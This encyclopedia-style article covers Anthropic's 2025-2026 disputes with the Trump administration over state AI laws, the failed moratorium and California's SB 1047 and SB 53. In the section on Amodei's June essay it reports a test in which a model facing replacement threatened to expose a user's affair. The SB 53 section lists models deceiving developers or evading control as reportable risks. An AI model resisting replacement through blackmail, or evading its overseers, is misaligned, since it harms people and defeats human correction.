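# Anthropic's policy disputes with the Trump administration, 2025 to 2026

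## Anthropic and the Trump administration's AI policy before the dispute

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco and a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It sells access to its models under the name Claude. Between mid-2025 and late 2026 it publicly opposed the Trump administration over state AI laws, chip exports, military use of its models and the speed of AI development. Federal officials could grant or withhold contracts, permits and licences that mattered to its business. The disputes raised the question of how much independence a company can keep when it openly opposes the AI policy of a government whose goodwill it depends on. The two sides were initially closer than their later disputes suggest.

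### The company and its bet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ran research at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, until he left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020. He explained why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The group had been measuring what researchers now call scaling laws, which describe how AI systems with fairly simple algorithms get better at all kinds of mental tasks as developers add computing power and data. Training a model then cost $1,000 or $10,000, but the group expected the trend to hold at a billion dollars and beyond, with large consequences for the economy and national security. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders mostly accepted the forecast but were not serious enough about building such systems safely. He and six others founded Anthropic.

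Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI while building it, a position it describes as a "calculated bet" in a passage that Frazier (2026) quotes at length in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. It argues that if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. The bet can succeed only if abstaining would not stop powerful AI from arriving, and if a careful company at the frontier changes how its rivals behave or how the technology turns out.

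Michael Froman, Amodei's host at the Council, raised the cynical view that Anthropic's mission was marketing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had paid for years of research into the inner workings of AI models when that research had no commercial value, and had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT made chatbots popular. He also cited its "responsible scaling policy", the first of its kind, which committed the company to tighten safeguards as its models grew more dangerous. Other developers published similar policies within months. Outsiders can read the research and check the dates of the policies, but they cannot check why Anthropic delayed Claude or what it lost by doing so.

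The bet also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money, so the safety and commercial arguments support much the same conduct, and an observer can rarely tell which one motivated a decision. Frazier praises much of Amodei's policy thinking but advises lawmakers to keep some skepticism, because Amodei has a large financial stake in the company whose regulation he discusses.

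Anthropic's money comes from selling Claude and from very large investments. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) listed its customers as Fortune 500 companies, federal agencies, small businesses and consumers. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company's run rate, meaning current sales expressed as a yearly figure, had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months to October 2025.

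Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public, states that directors must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, chooses the directors who will form a majority of the board. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the vote, through a single special share, on matters that go to stockholders generally.

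How much this protects the mission is debatable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. The balancing duty legally allows directors to give up revenue for the mission but doesn't specify how much, and it doesn't require them to enter a dispute with a president. In practice, the founders make these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the shares because of the company's public benefit status, particularly after its dispute with the Pentagon. The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

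### The administration's agenda and its reasons

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which, among other things, had required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. Trump signed a second order on January 23, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. That order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order for obstacles to that policy, told agencies to suspend or rescind any actions that stood in its way, and gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

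Vice President JD Vance gave the reasoning at an international summit in Paris on February 11, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In a widely quoted line, he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) records that he also said not all safety concerns "go out the window", a qualification that critics tended to omit.

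Vance also made an economic argument in his Paris speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and could kill the industry just as it takes off. He pointed to the European Union's data protection law, under which small firms pay endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, and some block European users. A startup with ten employees can't spread the cost of a legal department over billions in sales as a large company can. The suspicion that safety rules protect big developers was therefore part of federal policy eight months before any official directed it at Anthropic by name.

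State laws added to the worry. An AI service sold online reaches customers in every state, so its developer may have to comply with fifty sets of state laws or build everything to the strictest standard. *White House's AI Action Plan* (Klayman, Jolly and colleagues, 2025) describes a patchwork of sometimes conflicting state laws that affects innovation, compliance and the predictability of policy. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* calls for Congress and the administration to write a national framework to protect interstate AI commerce.

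The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), describes a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The rival is China, and the plan's most concrete concern is electricity. It says American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. If that picture is right, a year lost to drafting rules does harm that advocates of those rules seldom consider.

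The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, sets out how the White House meant to approach AI. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether federal or state. It recommends that federal agencies consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding AI funding and limit that funding where the state's rules might waste it, but says Washington should not interfere with states that pass "prudent laws". The plan also acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it recommends federal research on that problem and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Even so, the administration treated AI mainly as a source of growth and national power and regarded early regulation as the larger danger.

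David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, was the official most closely tied to the agenda. In December 2024, Trump picked him as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and as head of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (McKenzie 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*). When the Action Plan came out, Sacks argued in a statement carried by Construction Dive that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power.

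Sacks gave up the adviser's post in March 2026, saying in an interview reported by Reuters that his time as a special government employee had ended. He remained co-chair of the council with Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The council only gives advice, and its members are volunteers. According to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, almost all of the first 13 were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. None was from Anthropic or OpenAI. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still presented Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him calling the fear of AI harm a "panic".

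### Who can regulate AI, and what Washington can do to a developer

Congress can regulate AI because AI is sold across state lines. Federal agencies can use powers Congress has already given them, such as those over unfair business practices or exports. States can also regulate AI under their general authority to protect residents, unless federal law stops them.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer preemption where a state rule conflicts with a federal one or where Congress has taken over a whole field. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone; he needs a statute, or an agency acting within powers that Congress gave it. The Action Plan was weaker still than an executive order because it is not formally binding (Rubin,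 Damle and colleagues, 2025). The White House could steer money away from a state and ask the Federal Communications Commission whether state AI rules obstructed the agency's work, but the states kept their power to legislate.

Over a developer, as opposed to a state, a federal government has five main levers:

- Legislation can impose duties on developers or remove the state laws they would otherwise face. It needs votes in Congress, and in 2025 Congress had passed no general law on frontier models.
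- Lawsuits and investigations work through existing law. The government can sue a state over its AI statute, or pursue a company for deceptive practices. In the Action Plan the White House wanted less of the latter, and asked for a review of Federal Trade Commission cases that might burden AI.
- Procurement lets the government set terms as a customer. The plan recommended contracts only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".
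- Export licences control what technology may go abroad and, under the "deemed export" rule, what a company may share with foreign nationals inside the United States.
- Public pressure needs no statute at all. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", in a post that Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, quoted. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the firms they regulate.

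Only the first of these requires a majority in Congress. An administration that loses a vote there can still use the other four, and can target one company at a time. Courts can review many of these actions, but a ruling may come long after customers have reacted.

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic had itself urged the White House to expand one of these powers by strengthening export controls on chips and restricting the export of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It added that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them.

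### Where the two sides agreed in 2025

Anthropic and the administration agreed most easily on energy. In March, Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It proposed a national target of adding 50 gigawatts for the AI industry by that year, with faster permits and the use of federal land. The Action Plan contains no such target, but it recommends exempting many data center projects from lengthy environmental review and opening federal land to them. Anthropic's stake in energy policy has since grown, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion.

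Anthropic supported government use of AI about as strongly as the administration did. It wanted officials to find every place where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI there. The White House wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit to have access to a frontier language model. Anthropic then offered Claude across the federal government for $1.

Anthropic and the administration also cooperated on defence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million to develop prototypes for national security, and Amodei noted that Claude was already running on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir. Spread over two years, the sum came to about 1.4% of the annual revenue run rate that Amodei reported that October. The breach with the military in 2026 would threaten Anthropic less through the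 lost contract than through its effect on other customers and the rest of the government.

Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan on the day it appeared. It praised the plan's measures to speed up permits and expand federal use of AI, as well as its support for safety research and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Most of these positions served the company's commercial interests, since quicker permits lower its costs and federal adoption creates buyers for its product. The praise is therefore weak evidence of either deference or principle. Anthropic's objections are more informative. It wanted the government to require leading developers to report publicly on their safety testing, and it opposed both the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and a ten-year halt to state AI laws.

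The White House and Anthropic differed partly over timing. The White House described AI as being at an "early stage", while Anthropic had told it in March that systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If AI was at an early stage, lawmakers could wait for evidence of harm before writing rules, but on Anthropic's timeline those rules would come after the systems they were meant to govern.

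Anthropic and the administration disagreed less about preemption than either side's later rhetoric implied. Anthropic shared the administration's dislike of a "burdensome patchwork" of state laws and preferred a single national standard. But it opposed barring states from acting if the federal government failed to act. It wanted federal rules to come first, and the halt Congress had debated that summer would have stopped the states before those rules existed.

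## The 2025 proposal to bar state AI laws for ten years

On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released budget text that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The moratorium became part of H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Several of the largest AI developers had been asking the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Amodei criticized it in The New York Times.

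### What the House bill would have barred

Section 43201 of the US House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it covered existing laws as well as new ones. States could still have passed new laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to do so if they couldn't enforce them.

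The ban extended well beyond laws on chatbots because it also covered laws on automated decision systems. These included any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision. Software that scores tenants or prices insurance could fit that definition.

The bill had two exceptions. States could go on enforcing any provision that carried a criminal penalty, which the committee added after consulting consumer protection groups, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. They could also enforce laws that helped AI along, but only if a law met three conditions together:

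- Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures such as permits and zoning.
- It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling or liability, unless federal law imposed them or a general law applied them equally to comparable software.
- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

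The word "and" joined the three conditions, so on a literal reading a general consumer protection law would not have qualified merely by treating AI like other software. A court might have held that such a law doesn't regulate AI, but a company facing enforcement could have argued that the law was barred.

In a memo, Cantwell's staff listed laws they expected the ban to block. Colorado's law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. California's law required developers to publish information about their training data, and Utah's required certain businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. The list also included bans on rent-setting algorithms and the parts of 17 states' privacy laws that let residents opt out of automated profiling. A state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexual deepfake,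 but the victim might have lost the right to sue. Cantwell opposed the provision and read it broadly, though her staff marked some of the memo's readings as uncertain. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 affected laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

The House passed H.R. 1 in May by a single vote, after its Rules Committee defeated an attempt by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium. Most attention went to the bill's tax and spending provisions. On June 3, as Nguyen recounts in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, which could have reversed the result.

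### The case for a single set of rules

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. By then state legislatures were producing AI bills faster than Congress. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that states considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation.

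Startups objected to the cost of compliance, as Vance had in Paris. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a set of endorsements that the Senate Commerce Committee published.

Supporters also objected to one state making rules for others. A developer is unlikely to train separate models for California and Texas, so a California law on how to build models would in practice apply to Texans, who have no vote in California but are represented in Congress. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and an executive at an AI startup, said the moratorium would keep "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard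 Lutnick argued that the provision would let American companies build advanced technology for the military and critical industries without interference from hostile politicians.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast". The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers also supported it. OpenAI had asked the White House for a purely voluntary national framework and preemption of state AI laws. Google wanted preemption with a unified framework for frontier models, Meta wanted preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted preemption of state limits on model development. The American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, planned a seven-figure advertising campaign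 for the moratorium.

Anthropic's submission to the White House didn't mention preemption, but the company belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". The House provision, which Anthropic opposed, resembled TechNet's proposal but was much broader. It covered nearly all state AI laws and set no national standards.

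Critics of the patchwork argument replied that state AI laws differ but rarely conflict. Obsolete asked supporters for two laws that required opposite things, and Chilson answered with the 57 definitions. A company can comply with both Colorado's requirement to keep hiring data and Californians' right to have their data deleted, because California's law exempts data that other laws require a company to keep. The critics' reply is a good answer to supporters' frequent claim that state laws are "conflicting", but it doesn't address the complaint about cost, because a startup has to pay to understand fifty different laws even when it can obey them all.

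Obsolete also pointed out that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has still been closing the gap. That shows fast progress can coexist with regulation, but not that American state laws would have no downside. Mowshowitz raises a stronger objection in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. The moratorium would have blocked existing laws as well as future ones, so Congress evidently didn't need to act before the states did. It could wait to see which laws caused trouble and then preempt those. Supporters could reply that companies invest less while they wait, but this is an argument for a federal law on the troublesome subjects, whereas the House bill covered the whole field.

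### Amodei's essay of June 5

In the passages quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". But he considered the motives for it "understandable", citing the burden of inconsistent state laws and competition with China. He also praised the administration for restricting chip exports to China and making it easier to build AI infrastructure.

His first objection was that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". As evidence of unexpected behavior, he described a test of Anthropic's latest model in which a user gave the model access to his emails and told it that a newer model would soon replace it. The model threatened to send his wife evidence of his affair unless he dropped the plan. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the test "very contrived"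 in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. The objection requires only the premise that nobody in 2025 could know what AI systems would be doing in 2035, so it doesn't depend on the test.

Fast progress can also be an argument against regulating early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favored some regulation but warned that technology could overtake a detailed rulemaking process that takes years. To address this problem, Amodei favored disclosure rules, which don't require lawmakers to predict how models will work.

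Amodei's second objection was that without a plan for federal action, the moratorium would produce "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy in place. This objection would be weaker if Congress had been likely to use the ten years to write a law. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said the moratorium would give Congress the space to do so.

There were reasons to doubt that Congress would follow the moratorium with a federal AI law. Republicans could pass the moratorium with a simple majority because it was part of a budget bill, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Companies freed from state laws would also have had less reason to press for a federal one. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote an earlier AI safety bill, had noted in 2024 that Congress still had not passed a national privacy law six years after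 California passed its own. Even Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main House supporters, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing".

Amodei proposed a federal transparency law instead of the moratorium. It would require AI developers to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies and their plans for addressing serious risks, and disclose the safety measures they had taken after testing. Anthropic already published such information voluntarily. He wanted state laws to be similarly narrow until Congress acted, and he accepted that a federal standard could then replace them.

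Mittelsteadt agreed that national transparency rules were "absolutely the way to go", but thought fifty state versions would be burdensome and might make models harder to understand. Chilson noted that the leading state proposals included audits, algorithmic assessments and in some cases criminal penalties, so he saw the choice as one between a light federal law and intrusive state ones. Amodei could recommend modest state laws but could not make legislatures write them. By opposing the moratorium, he was defending the states' power to pass laws that he might have found too prescriptive. Reason also accused him of seeking protection from competitors, a charge that Sacks made publicly in October.

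### Anthropic's lobbying and the White House reaction

On May 30, six days before the essay, Albergotti reported in Semafor that Anthropic had been privately urging members of Congress to vote against the bill containing the moratorium. He cited two people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), but that figure covers every issue, and the amount spent on the moratorium is not broken out.

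Albergotti wrote that the lobbying angered White House staff who worked on AI policy, and that they came to see Anthropic as an obstacle. At a White House meeting, officials complained about the lobbying and about the company's hiring of people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years also annoyed the officials. The account of the meeting comes from one anonymous source. If it is accurate, the administration's irritation with Anthropic had several causes and began more than four months before Sacks's public accusation.

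Trump himself never said anything specific about the moratorium, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) observed, though Sacks and Lutnick publicly supported it. The White House science office, run by Kratsios, said it had "not been involved" in discussions of the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, although Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) later listed Kratsios among the supporters. Anthropic, like many Republicans, had therefore opposed several of Trump's senior officials on the moratorium, but it had not defied a public demand from Trump.

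### The Senate's broadband version

Republicans had to change the moratorium before the Senate could vote on it. They were using budget reconciliation, which let them avoid the 60-vote requirement. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they don't affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test.

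On June 5, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Senate Commerce Committee Republicans released a version of the proposal tied to federal spending. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chairman, proposed $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. A state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Later text used the term "temporary pause". On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the proposal complied with the Byrd Rule, which surprised lobbyists on both sides.

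Senators then argued over how much money was at stake. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell contended that the text endangered the whole $42.45 billion program. The text would have let the Commerce Department withdraw money already committed to a state and reissue it with the AI condition. Utah, for example, could have lost access to $317 million even if it never asked for any of the new funds. Cruz insisted that the program was optional and would not affect technology-neutral state laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* repeated this position.

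After the parliamentarian reopened the question on June 26, new wording put BEAD funding at risk only for states that accepted new money. Such a state could still have lost its entire BEAD grant in exchange for a small addition to it. Poorer, rural states, which regulated AI least, had the most reason to accept. According to Obsolete, BEAD money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. New York and California, by contrast, could have refused the money and kept the laws that supporters of the moratorium complained about.

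### The five-year compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. She wanted to preserve state child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt laws on subjects including child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The exemption applied only if a law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

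That condition could have undone the concession. That same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden on AI disproportionate. They concluded that the deal would probably not save the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. More than 130 child-safety, consumer and technology groups raised the same problem, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. R Street defended the deal as a path forward.

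On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, persuaded the podcaster Steve Bannon to devote an hour of his program to attacking the compromise. Davis later told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise that evening, saying the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the provision.

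Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed the moratorium. Together with Blackburn and a united Democratic caucus, they made 50 votes, and Susan Collins of Maine gave the amendment a majority. Early on July 1 the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, and the four Republicans who had already made a majority possible are a better measure of the defeat. Chilson said that the vote wasn't a real contest and that its lopsided result was a way to save face, and Mowshowitz accepted that account. Trump signed H.R. 1 on July 4 without the moratorium.

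### Who defeated it

Well before that night, state officials had made it acceptable for Republicans to oppose the moratorium. Forty attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states had objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The compromise collapsed when Blackburn, an ally of child-safety groups and musicians, changed her mind.

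Republican staff members and lobbyists credited Bannon and Davis with the final day's outcome. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium because it was concerned about AI risk. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Trump's silence also mattered. Davis said he had urged the president to stay neutral, and Trump never gave an endorsement that some senators might have followed.

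Anthropic barely appears in these accounts. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits governors, attorneys general, conservative commentators, religious organizations, unions and more than 100 advocacy groups, and names no AI company among the opponents. AP mentions "some tech companies" without identifying them. Bannon was not an ally of Anthropic, and listed Amodei among four men who he said did not have the country's best interests at heart. The reasons senators gave concerned children, performers and states' rights. Mowshowitz, whose main worry is catastrophic risk from AI, wrote that the opposition that killed the moratorium seemed to have almost nothing to do with that risk.

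The moratorium would most likely have failed without Anthropic. None of these accounts identifies a senator whose vote the company changed, though private lobbying leaves little public record. Albergotti had predicted in May that Anthropic's lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference, because the moratorium already faced serious obstacles in Congress and the courts. Still, it may have helped opponents that a leading AI developer was willing to live with state laws.

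The states kept their power to regulate AI, but Amodei did not get the federal transparency standard he wanted. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working for preemption, and its supporters tried again before the end of the year.

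## California's SB 53 and Anthropic's support for it

Without a federal moratorium, California could pass the kind of narrow transparency law that Amodei wanted from states until Congress acted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed a more demanding bill by the same author. Anthropic's arguments over that bill explain much of what it later accepted in SB 53.

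### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also have needed a way to turn those models off. The bill would have required annual outside audits as well, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

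On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The bill as then written let the state sue a developer for large penalties because its safety plan fell short of "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months drafting its own responsible scaling policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It warned that a new state agency with no experience building AI models could easily require the wrong things.

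Anthropic wanted developers to design and publish their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, or lied about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, unlike a laptop maker, whom courts don't blame when a terrorist uses its machine to plan one. The company also asked legislators to drop the proposed new agency, leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

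This approach lets companies experiment, but the threat of liability is a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay, and Wiener worried most about disasters of that size.

Legislators adopted many of the amendments and rejected many others. In a second letter to Newsom, sent on August 21 and signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits were "likely" to outweigh its costs, but that the company was "not certain of this". Amodei liked that the bill required developers to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, and that it tied their liability to the plan's quality. He still worried about how a state agency would shape the mandatory audits, and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

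Amodei also wrote that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. He therefore listed stronger incentives, such as liability, among three essential elements of any law on frontier models.

Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, and OpenAI's leaders opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone had deployed the model in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

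### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about risks, which legislators can use to write better laws later.

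The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Under the full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning counts towards that total. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. In an earlier version, a California State Assembly committee set the revenue threshold at $100 million to spare smaller startups. SB 53 therefore kept the focus on size that Newsom had criticized in SB 1047, but it required much less of the companies it covered.

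Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
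- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful federal activity and information that people can readily find elsewhere. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes discrimination, job losses and harms that build up over many small incidents.

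A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

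Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These public reports aren't required for models used only inside the company, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

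The deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" to that office is 15 days from discovery, the period that Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
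- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with evidence that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), the San Francisco Public Press criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility.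 An engineer who discovers a danger outside their job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Anthropic had complained in 2024 that SB 1047's whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. At the annualized revenue Amodei reported in October 2025, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 75 minutes. A public finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine would.

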